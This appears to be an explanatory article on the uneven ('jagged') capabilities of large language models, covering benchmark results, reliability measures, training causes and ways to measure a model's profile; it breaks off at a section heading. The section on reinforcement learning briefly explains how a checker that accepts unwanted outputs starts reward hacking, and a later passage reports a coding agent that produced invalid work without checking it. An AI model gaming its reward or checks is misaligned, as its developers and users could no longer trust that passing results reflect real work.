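# Uneven AI Capabilities and Scientific Discovery: Why Strong Models Stay Unreliable and How to Use Them in Research

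## What an uneven capability profile is

An uneven capability profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the human pattern, with expert-level results on some tasks and failures on easy ones. Most writers on artificial intelligence (AI) call such a profile "jagged", and they mainly apply the word to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. By late 2026 the contrast in these systems was extreme. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a reported Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers. Lean is a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. The same team, at Google, also asked models how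 many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph had no steam rising from them, and models from several companies failed to give the correct answer, four.

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict the next word of a text. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) that the model repeatedly receives a passage with its last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Each time, a separate program adjusts the numbers to make the actual word more probable. Further training, some of it on human ratings of answers, turns the model into a system that can hold a conversation, write code or work through a mathematics problem.

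An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools, for instance by writing a program and running it. The software that runs the agent is its scaffold. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of test items meant to measure an ability. A verifier is anything that decides whether an output is right, such as a proof checker, a test suite, an experiment or a human expert.

### What leading models fail to see

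*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the low end of the profile. It introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 visual tasks with five images each, 85 items in all. In some tasks, the viewer counts things, such as the separate loops in a tangle of rope. In others, the viewer follows a line through its crossings and lists the labels along it, or finds the shapes that exactly match a template. A person solves these by looking, forming a guess and looking again. To test whether models do anything equivalent, Zhang and colleagues used irregular positions, shapes and paths that no short verbal description can capture. A program drew each figure, which fixed the correct answer, and an image generator then redrew it as a realistic scene, turning abstract regions into fields seen from the air.

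Without tools, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 9 of the 85 items, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led most reasoning and coding leaderboards at the time, solved three items, or 3.5%. Three human participants averaged 96.1% and spent about half a minute on each item.

More computation made little difference. Switching GPT-5.5 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6% and multiplied the cost per item almost a hundredfold. At the lowest setting, the model also scored 2.4% when Zhang and colleagues removed the picture. Models undercounted more as scenes grew more crowded, usually lost track of a path within its first one or two steps, and tended to report that two different panels were identical.

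Tools helped much more. When Zhang and colleagues let agents write and run their own image-processing code, Claude Fable 5 rose to 50.6%, GPT-5.5 to 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, to 24.7%. The gains were largest where comparing shapes reduces to a clean calculation. No agent solved any of the tangled-loop items. In one maze, an agent's code labeled a shadowed hedge as a corridor, and the agent accepted the resulting path even though the error was easy to see in its own annotated image. Each item took an agent 12 to 15 minutes.

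The study used only three participants and five images per task, and the scenes are synthetic. These limits cast little doubt on the 85-percentage-point gap between people and the best unaided model, but they make the ranking of the models uncertain, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 differ by only six items.

All three companies have since released stronger models, which score better on comparable tests but still well below people. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes 522 questions about what photographs and short videos imply, such as which way the wind is blowing a flag. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 53.6% correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 40.8%, up from 34.5% for Claude Fable 5. The human baseline was 93.1%. Models do even worse at counting objects in videos. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), no tested model gave the exact count more than 27.6%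 of the time, while the weakest of 20 volunteers reached 71.2% on a sample of the same videos.

Visual ability is itself uneven, and models do well on some visual tasks. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 interior photographs, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ties with the human score. ARC Prize lists scores between 97% and 100% for the leading models of November 2026 on the third ARC-AGI test, part of a series of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. A label as broad as "visual reasoning" therefore predicts little about how well a model will do on the next visual task.

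### Where the idea came from

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could be superhuman at some demanding tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones. He found that high-level reasoning needed little computation compared with low-level perception, the opposite of what people expect from how much effort each takes them. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and ActiveVision fits it well. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which handled complex language tasks after seeing only a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

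The current vocabulary dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. One set of 18 tasks, on developing a new product, was within the model's abilities. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better.

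Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose another task because it lay outside the model's abilities. It was a business case in which the consultants had to combine spreadsheet figures with interview notes. Those using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. The result shows that trained professionals, working on material from their own field, could not reliably tell when they had crossed the boundary of what the model could do. But a single task, picked because the model would do badly, cannot show how often AI harms professional work. The boundary is called a jagged frontier because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

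In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" for how the best models could solve complex mathematical problems and still claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. His term describes a property of the system, whereas the earlier "jagged technological frontier" of Dell'Acqua and colleagues describes a boundary between tasks, but writers now use the two almost interchangeably.

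### Uneven compared with whom

How difficult a task is depends on who or what attempts it. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is trivial for a calculator but laborious for a person, while following a rope through a tangle is easy for a person but hard for the models of mid-2026. Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore define jaggedness relative to a human population, either typical adults or experts in the task. The choice of population matters because a mathematics score far above the average adult's may be ordinary among mathematicians.

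People are uneven too. Many excellent theorists, for example, do poor experimental work. Morris and colleagues therefore use groups of people as the baseline, though they note that even a group average has peaks and valleys. They define a model as smooth if it has the same peaks and valleys as people, or if it falls short of people by the same margin everywhere. In both cases their jaggedness index, a single number for the spread of a model's scores relative to human ones, would be zero.

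This departure from the human pattern matters because it makes a model's abilities hard to infer from its test results. Mitchell's essay in Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), points out that in people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, while in current AI it often does not. Examinations and job interviews depend on that link. A bar exam tests a small part of what a lawyer does, and it works because people who can answer its questions without having memorised a large part of the internet can usually do much of the rest. When a model passes the same exam, we can't infer from its score that it can do the rest of a lawyer's work. Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and proposes adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, whose abilities also can't be inferred from exams.

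The objection has some force against the way researchers choose test questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question for their exam only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts and such a failure would look absurd to a reader. A benchmark built this way proves that models fail at some kinds of easy questions and shows which kinds, but it overstates how often they fail at easy questions in ordinary use.

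### Peak, average and reliability

Two people can agree about every result and still disagree about whether a model is good at a task, because "good" can refer to peak ability, average accuracy or reliability. Peak ability is the best result the model can reach. Researchers estimate it by letting the model try several times and counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. Average accuracy is the share of single attempts that succeed, and most published scores measure this. Reliability is how consistently the model gives correct results on a given kind of task. A strict measure of reliability counts a question as solved only if every attempt succeeds.

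*Humanity's First Exam* measures all three on elementary questions. It contains 544 prompts in families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on them in late 2026. The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They got at least one of four attempts right in every family, but on the strict measure, which requires all four to be right, they averaged 85.8%. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led on the strict measure, with 92.4%. Among 12 representative models, the lowest strict score was 18.6%, although each model got at least one attempt right in at least 98.5% of the families. Visual questions accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with them than with text questions.

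The same split appears in material closer to research. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports a test of 161 questions about scientific images, such as reading a protein's weight off a gel, with each question run three times. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar peak ability, each solving about three-quarters of the questions at least once. But GPT-6 Astra got 63% right on all three runs, while Kimi K3.1 Pro got only 45%.

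Average accuracy can hide such differences completely. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than twenty models, most of them small, on several equivalent wordings of each question. It ranked 118 pairs of models with nearly the same average accuracy, once by whether at least one of five wordings succeeded and once by whether all five did. The two rankings disagreed in 53% of the pairs. With two attempts per question and a fixed average accuracy, a model that gains on one measure loses the same amount on the other. This is because a model that answers a question correctly with probability *A* has a 1 − (1 − *A*)² chance of at least one success and an *A*² chance of two, and these always add up to 2*A*.

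Faghih and colleagues also found that rewording a question usually changes the outcome more than repeating it. On one set of factual questions, two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. A reliability score based on repeated runs of one prompt therefore likely overstates the model's reliability, at least for people who phrase requests in their own way.

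Agreement between runs does not prove that a model is reliable either. Elorian lists six questions, including the one about the flag, on which GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer on each of three attempts. Asking the same model again, or asking one of the other two, would not have revealed these errors.

A model can thus be very capable at its best and still be unreliable, and which matters more depends on the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities. An employee has to fail rarely, because the employer must deal with the failures as well as the successes. A discovery needs only one success that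 somebody can recognise. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that passes, so a model that usually fails may still settle a famous conjecture.

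## How training produces strengths beside gaps

The proof checker that lets a mathematician discard failed attempts can also be used to train the model. A developer gives the model thousands of problems, has a program check every answer, and strengthens whatever behaviour led to the correct ones. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy's view that it became the major new stage of training in 2025. It is the usual explanation for why models are so good at mathematics and code, but it leaves much of the unevenness in their abilities unexplained. Researchers have proposed three further causes: uneven training data, intermediate steps that a network only partly learns, and human abilities that leave little trace in text.

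### One training update, step by step

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess puzzles with a widely used version of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One update begins with a puzzle. The model writes several attempts at it, say eight, which differ because the model picks each move at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A checker compares each attempt with the known solution. The reward *r* is 1 if every move matches and 0 otherwise. The training program then works out how each attempt did compared with the group:

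advantage = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the network's numbers to make the choices in the correct attempts slightly more probable and those in the wrong ones slightly less. Then it moves on to the next puzzle.

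If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time, which depends on its earlier training. Shen and colleagues found that models trained on more human games beforehand improved faster during reinforcement learning and were stronger after the same amount of it. They found the same pattern in a language model with a billion adjustable numbers that they trained on mathematical text.

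The checker in this set-up evaluates only the moves the model plays. A move guessed luckily after poor reasoning gets the same reward as one found by sound calculation, and the update strengthens the poor reasoning along with the guess. When the checker accepts something the developers didn't want, the update strengthens that too, which is how reward hacking begins.

In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy lists three conditions a task must meet for this kind of practice. The model must be able to start over, make many attempts, and have each attempt scored automatically. A mathematics problem with a known answer meets all three, but a two-week experiment on living cells does not, because a single round of eight attempts would require eight sets of cells and two weeks for one small adjustment. Disputed feedback causes a different problem. If two referees disagree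 about whether a paper is good, the reward depends partly on which one reads it, and some of the updates push the model in the wrong direction.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it choose its best existing answers more often. Shen and colleagues found evidence of both in chess models. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never played, but it also strengthened wrong ones. Accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, while the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly.

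For frontier models, the mechanism predicts fast progress on work that a program can check, and slow progress on work such as choosing a research question, which may take years to judge. Progress has broadly followed this pattern, but the evidence is observational. Developers also have a great deal of text about mathematics and code and strong commercial reasons to improve models at them, so checkability may not explain all of the progress there. Karpathy's example, quoted by Willison, contrasts OpenAI's paid coding agent, which can spend an hour restructuring a whole code base, with ChatGPT's free voice mode, which fumbles simple questions. Willison notes that the voice mode uses a model from the GPT-4o era, so the contrast is partly between an old model and a new one.

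If models improved equally fast at work that no program can grade, that would count against this explanation. Finding good substitutes for automatic checks would also make the explanation less useful for predicting future progress. Karpathy expects that almost everything can become verifiable to some extent, for example by having a panel of language models judge a piece of writing.

### What developers choose to include

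Being easy to check does not guarantee that models will do a task well. A simple program can count the r's in "strawberry", yet models have got the number wrong. The best unaided model also failed most of the tasks in ActiveVision, even though developers could generate and mark similar tasks automatically.

Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, addresses this by adding a second condition. In the talk transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he says models peak where tasks are "verifiable" and "labs care". Companies build practice environments for work that customers will pay for, especially programming, and leave out many checkable tasks with little economic value. He points out that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, could restructure a 100,000-line code base. Yet when someone wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away, the best models advised walking there, which would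 have left the car behind.

Karpathy uses chess as an example of the same choice at an earlier stage, when developers assemble the text for pretraining, the initial training on predicting the next word. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and many people saw the improvement as a sign of general progress. Karpathy attributes it to a "huge amount of chess data" that someone at OpenAI decided to add, and says he saw this in public information on the internet.

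An appendix to OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) confirms part of the story. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games recorded move by move, and only games by players with an Elo rating of 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player. The cutoff means somebody selected the games. But the passage doesn't give the number of games or compare them with the data for GPT-3.5, so Karpathy's explanation that the games caused the improvement is still an inference, though a plausible one.

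Experiments on small models make it more plausible. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained the same 25-million-parameter network on different sets of chess positions, each paired with the best move. After training on 13.3 million puzzle positions, the network found the best move in 81.7% of test positions from checkmate puzzles. After training on 54,681 positions from games between chess engines, it found the best move in 2.2% and often failed to produce a legal move at all. ChessGPT, an earlier model 120 times larger and trained on games, puzzles and chess websites, found the best move in 27.9% of the same test positions.

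In Tang's comparison, the puzzle set was about 240 times larger than the engine set and also closer to the test, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the kind. The ChessGPT result is more informative because it shows that a much smaller network can win if its training data resemble the test closely enough.

Data also matter for general ability. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the public training recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years and measured how much computing power each improvement saved. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The study used small-scale experiments and ten fairly easy benchmarks, so the ratio may differ at the frontier.

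If developers' choices shape the profile, gaps should close one at a time, as developers notice a failure and add data to fix it. The model should then improve on that task, but not much on tasks a person would consider similar. The strawberry question fits this pattern, since Karpathy thinks developers have patched it, and the car-wash question took its place. If models improved equally on well-covered and neglected subjects as they grew, that would count against the explanation. Morris and colleagues suggest that more varied pretraining data may smooth a model's profile while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sharpens it, but they tested neither idea.

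### A model that solves only the hard puzzles

Companies rarely publish their models' training data, so outsiders can seldom trace a particular failure to a specific gap in that data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, showed such a connection by building a model whose entire training set was known.

The model plays the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they run in order from 1 to 15. Bhatia wrote each game as a sequence of symbols. The first 16 describe the starting board, each later one names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the puzzle as solved. A conventional algorithm, the teacher, solved a million randomly chosen boards. Bhatia then trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol in these sequences, as language models do with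 words.

The trained model solved 99.9% of 3,000 random test boards. It played the same moves as the teacher on 2,996 of them, found a different solution on two, and failed on two. It could not have memorised the answers, because the test boards were new to it and the puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable arrangements.

Bhatia next gave the model a board one move away from the solution. The model made a few moves and then lost the game by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same on a board that was already solved, where the right response was to end the game at once. It assigned a probability of over 97% to its first wrong moves, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

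This happened because Bhatia chose the boards by shuffling the tiles at random, and only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. A training set of a million boards would most likely contain none, leaving the model with no practice in starting from the boards that a six-year-old finds easiest.

The model had practised finishing such boards, however. Every one of the teacher's solutions passes through boards one or two moves from done, so the model completed these endings a million times during training. But they always came after a long string of moves, never directly after the 16 opening symbols. Coverage therefore depends on how a situation is presented to the model as well as on the situation itself. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a question changes a language model's answers more than repeating it does. Something similar may explain that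 result, although their experiment did not test for this.

The puzzle model supports the prediction that a model will be weak on inputs that are rare in its training data, even if people find them simple. Joshua Gans's model of local reliability also supports this prediction, because it traces unreliability to gaps in a system's training data. The effect is harder to predict in a frontier model, because its training data are far more varied and because it can write a program to solve a sliding puzzle instead of choosing moves from learned patterns.

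### Intermediate steps that a network only partly learns

Training data coverage does not fully explain where a network fails. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) compared networks with the same architecture and the same training data on a task that has two layers, both known exactly, and found large differences between the networks.

In each round, the network receives a board of four records, each of which puts a small weight into one of five slots. The lower layer of the task adds up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in the first slot. A board is low if that total is at most 1, high if it is at least 2, and neutral in between. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged.

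The network has to predict the probabilities for the next board, which depend on the mode. When the mode is off, the next board is low with probability 1/2, neutral with probability 1/4 and high with probability 1/4. When it is on, the probabilities of low and high are swapped. Two histories that end on the same neutral board can require different predictions, so the network has to identify the current board's category and also use information from earlier in the history.

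Tsiokos first trained small recurrent networks, which carry information from one round to the next, on the prediction alone, without giving them the totals. They were almost perfect on naturally generated sequences, with an average error of at most 0.0003 bits, less than one-thirtieth of the threshold Tsiokos had set for success. A predictor that knew the current board exactly but ignored the history had an average error of 0.0135 bits.

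Tsiokos then constructed 576 histories, each with a low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones. On the worst of these, the predicted odds differed from the correct odds by 0.25 to 0.26 in total variation distance, which measures how much probability is in the wrong place. The limit for passing was 0.02. The correct odds for the two modes are exactly 0.25 apart, so the worst errors were as large as mistaking one mode for the other. Ignoring the history would have given a smaller maximum error, 0.188. These errors were hidden in the average because long neutral runs are rare in natural sequences, with eight neutral boards in a row having a probability of 1 in 65,536.

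Tsiokos tested what the networks had learned about the totals using probes, simple classifiers that try to read a quantity from a network's internal state. Before training, a probe could read the first slot's total, which the prediction needs, on 26% to 37% of boards. After training, it could do so on 97% or 98%. For the other four slots, which the prediction never needs, the figure fell from about 30% to between 5% and 10%.

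Even the useful part was less reliable near the cutoffs between categories, where precision mattered most. Tsiokos tested three later networks, which had also trained on constructed histories, on all 24,435 possible boards. The networks made 473 category errors in total, 433 of them on boards whose first-slot total lay within one-twelfth of a cutoff. A slightly wrong total changes the category only when the correct total is near a cutoff.

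Three further experiments each changed one factor and kept the training data the same. They show that a network can fail at different points between learning a step and using it.

- **Connection.** Some networks learned to output the totals as well as the prediction, but the totals did not feed into the prediction. These networks misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. When Tsiokos connected the two outputs, the misreadings fell to 117, 43 and 39.
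- **Encoding.** Other networks received the exact totals as input. With a separate input for each possible value, they misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. With the same totals written as plain numbers, they misread 317, 121 and 10.
- **Preservation.** A network that computed every total correctly then went on training for the prediction alone. After one update, it still gave correct totals on only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences in the three runs. When Tsiokos stopped the prediction training from changing that network, all 1,555 stayed correct.

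The data were the same within each comparison, so coverage cannot explain these differences. But some errors remain unexplained. Several networks that received perfect totals still failed the prediction test, and Tsiokos could not find the source of 19 of the 42 failures examined most closely in the later networks. Teaching the intermediate step did not reliably reduce errors either. Networks that also learned to output the totals made more errors than networks trained on the prediction alone.

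The study suggests that a larger model may answer a direct question about a step correctly but still misuse that step in a longer task, and that training for one ability can damage another. Tsiokos calls the extension to larger systems "a test to run". The networks had about 40,000 adjustable numbers, while a language model has billions, and each condition had only three runs. The explanation would be much weaker for large models if researchers traced a known intermediate quantity through one and found that it reached the final answer whenever the model computed it.

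### Abilities that leave little trace

A coding agent can have a skill and not use it when the task calls for it. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to write a web application for practising three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but none completed the task reliably, most often because the endgames were invalid. In one, it was White's turn although Black was in check. The application had loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. When the researchers gave the coding agent Claude Code repeated feedback, it kept using the same failing strategy.

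From the outside, this resembles Tsiokos's unconnected networks, but Mineault and colleagues explain it differently. They argue that a novice programmer would at least check that the application did what it was for. This checking happens in the programmer's head and rarely appears in the finished code, so a model trained on finished code gets little evidence of the process that made it good. They use the term "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Like dark matter in astronomy, these functions are detected through their effects.

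They name six such areas. Metacognition means monitoring one's own work and knowing one's limits, and cognitive flexibility means changing strategy when the old one fails. Abductive reasoning, which is especially important for science, means inferring a new explanation from observations. The others are social and common-sense reasoning, emotional intelligence, and lifelong learning. Current models lack the last of these because they do not keep learning from use.

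Mineault and colleagues also examined the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They sorted the benchmarks using an existing three-level scheme, which runs from abilities AI has largely mastered to abilities AI researchers have rarely explored. Almost all the benchmarks reached only the middle level. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which tests cooperation with customers. If developers optimise for what they measure, third-level abilities will lag, and the lag will not show in published scores.

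The most quantitative evidence concerns long tasks. If a task has *n* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. People do better than this rule predicts, and Mineault and colleagues suggest this is partly because people notice and correct their mistakes.

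They test the idea with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a given success rate. Under the constant-risk rule, the horizon for 80% success should be about 0.32 times the horizon for 50% success. Early GPT models came close to that ratio. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, it has been about 0.2, and for people it is 0.04. A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Someone who completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete half of three-hour tasks under constant risk, half of five-hour tasks with the models' ratio, and half of 25-hour tasks with the human ratio. From GPT-4 to Mythos, the 50% horizon rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio barely changed.

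Missing metacognition is only one possible reason for the gap in the ratios. A group of strong and weak performers also produces a curve that flattens as tasks get longer, because the strong performers account for most of the successes on long tasks. The human figure could therefore reflect differences between people as well as each person's ability to recover from mistakes.

The ARC-AGI series, which Mineault and colleagues use as their example of models struggling with unfamiliar rules, supports the claim that unmeasured abilities lag. The series gave developers a public target, and leading models have now nearly solved its third version. But that success weakens the second claim, that models need records of human thought to acquire such abilities. ActiveVision also fits the argument poorly, because the three-level scheme lists visual perception as mastered and visual attention as partly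 mastered. The very large gap between models and people on ActiveVision tasks therefore falls outside the areas where the argument predicts the worst failures.

Mineault and colleagues propose a direct test of the second claim. They would collect about 500 hours of data, including eye movements, spoken accounts of thinking and brain recordings, from people doing tasks that depend on the missing abilities, and use it in training. If models trained this way became less uneven than models trained on the same amount of ordinary behavioural data, that would strongly support the explanation. If ordinary training closed the gaps first, which they accept may happen, the missing data would not have been necessary.

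### One failure, several explanations

All four causes could produce the car-wash answer. Perhaps no developer rewarded models for answering questions like this one correctly. People seldom write down that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so the training text may hardly mention it. The model may have learned the fact but fail to use it when choosing between walking and driving. Or it may not routinely check whether a plan achieves its purpose.

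*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) tries to describe such causes in a single mathematical framework. It treats training as distributing a limited amount of pressure to improve, with some capabilities receiving much more than others. Data, rewards and interactions between abilities would then all affect capabilities by changing how training distributes this pressure. The framework lets researchers describe the causes in the same terms, but to explain a particular failure they would still have to measure how the pressure was distributed.

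Experiments can do more to separate the explanations. If a model answers correctly as soon as someone asks where the car needs to be, it had the fact but did not use it. If training on a few hundred similar questions fixes the car-wash error but the model still advises leaving a bicycle at home when it needs repair, the developers have filled a gap in the data without fixing the wider weakness. If asking the model to check its plan against the goal removes both errors, the model could already check its plan but tended not to do so unprompted.

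## Measuring a model's profile before relying on it

Follow-up questions like those about the car wash help explain a failure after someone notices it. But a researcher who plans to rely on a model needs to anticipate its failures on tasks nobody has given it yet. Published scores are a poor guide because most are averages over tasks the researcher will never do and are based on single attempts.

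### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues start from a list of tasks and express the model's score on each one relative to people. They take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how much people differ from one another:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

A *z* of 1 means that the model scores one standard deviation above the average of the comparison group. Any value above 3 then becomes 3, and any value below −3 becomes −3. Without this clipping, a single task at which the model is vastly superhuman would swamp all the others. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across the *N* tasks:

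*J* = √[ Σ (*z* − mean *z*)² / *N* ]

The paper's worked example uses two of Google's models and two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition with 15 questions. People averaged 6.24 on it, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its *z* is 6.96 / 3.5, or 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC puzzle sets, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, so its *z* there is −1.02.

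| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because Gemini 3 Pro improved much more in visual reasoning than in mathematics. Morris and colleagues describe this as the model becoming smoother, but they present the numbers only to illustrate the method and don't endorse either benchmark.

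Part of the fall comes from the tests themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room left to improve on AIME but a lot on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Full marks would give a *z* of 2.50 on AIME and only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with full marks on both would still have an index of 0.47.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. The mathematics baseline comes from an expert group and the puzzle baseline from people in general. Most adults would solve very few AIME questions, so using them as the mathematics baseline would probably raise both models' mathematics scores to the ceiling of 3. The index would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

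Adding a task can change the result even more. If the list included a third task on which Gemini 3 Pro fell three standard deviations below people, its index would rise from 0.91 to 2.19, even though the model had not changed. Such a task would not be hard to find, since leading models did very badly at following lines and counting loops in ActiveVision.

Morris and colleagues discuss several principled ways to choose tasks. One is to use psychological theories of intelligence, which list ten to twenty broad abilities. This keeps the profile short and readable, but nobody has shown that a model's score on such an ability predicts its performance at work. Another is to use lists of occupational skills, which are closer to practice but much longer. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. A third is to use the tasks people already give to models,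 though these change as the models do.

The list of *z*-scores is more useful than the index for choosing what work to give a model, because the index doesn't show where the model is weak or whether it is good. The index is better for comparing successive models on a fixed set of tasks. Either way, the test should include the tools the model will have in practice. Testing Claude Fable 5 without tools, for example, would not have shown how much it gained on ActiveVision from running its own code.

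### Why users meet more errors than the average suggests

Even a long list of tasks leaves gaps where a model can fail. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) works out what this means for users by comparing a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model can answer correctly, and the planks between them are answers it has to work out from the nearest things it knows. Longer planks sag more, which means the model's answers are less reliable where the gaps in its knowledge are wider.

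Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who lists the spans finds an average length of 5 metres. Someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark that gives each topic equal weight is like the engineer's list, while a user with tasks from all over the subject is like the walker.

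The effect is stronger when the pylons are placed at random, because the gap around a randomly chosen task is then, on average, twice as long as the average gap. Gans also assumes that correct answers drift unpredictably from one task to the next. The model's expected squared error is then *ab* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the distances to the nearest pylons on either side. This error is zero at a pylon and largest halfway between two, and across a whole gap it averages one-sixth of the gap's length.

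Whether to use an AI model for a task depends on how much harm its errors would do. In Gans's model, a user who relies on the AI gains 1 − (squared error / *q*), where *q* is high if mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A user who doesn't rely on it gains 0. If *q* = 1, the user breaks even on a 6-metre span. On average, a task on a short span of 2 metres is then worth 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, and a task on a long span of 8 metres is worth 1 − 8/6, or −0.33.

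A user who can't tell the spans apart and uses the model for everything loses 0.13 per task on average. Someone who knows where the pylons are uses the same model only on the short spans and gains 0.13 per task. The first user would have taken the engineer's 5-metre average as a reason to go ahead, since 5 is less than 6.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This halves the expected error everywhere, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. A better model can therefore make fewer errors and still surprise its users.

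Gans's argument is purely theoretical, and it depends on which tasks people bring to the model. If most users ask for things that developers trained the model to do, they will see fewer errors than the engineer's average suggests. Researchers are less likely to benefit, because new questions tend to differ from anything already written down.

Users can learn from experience where a model is reliable, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways at once or when reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks. The consultants in the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues knew their own field well and still misjudged where GPT-4 would fail. That is a reason to test a model deliberately instead of relying on daily use to reveal where it fails.

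### How long a task a model can finish

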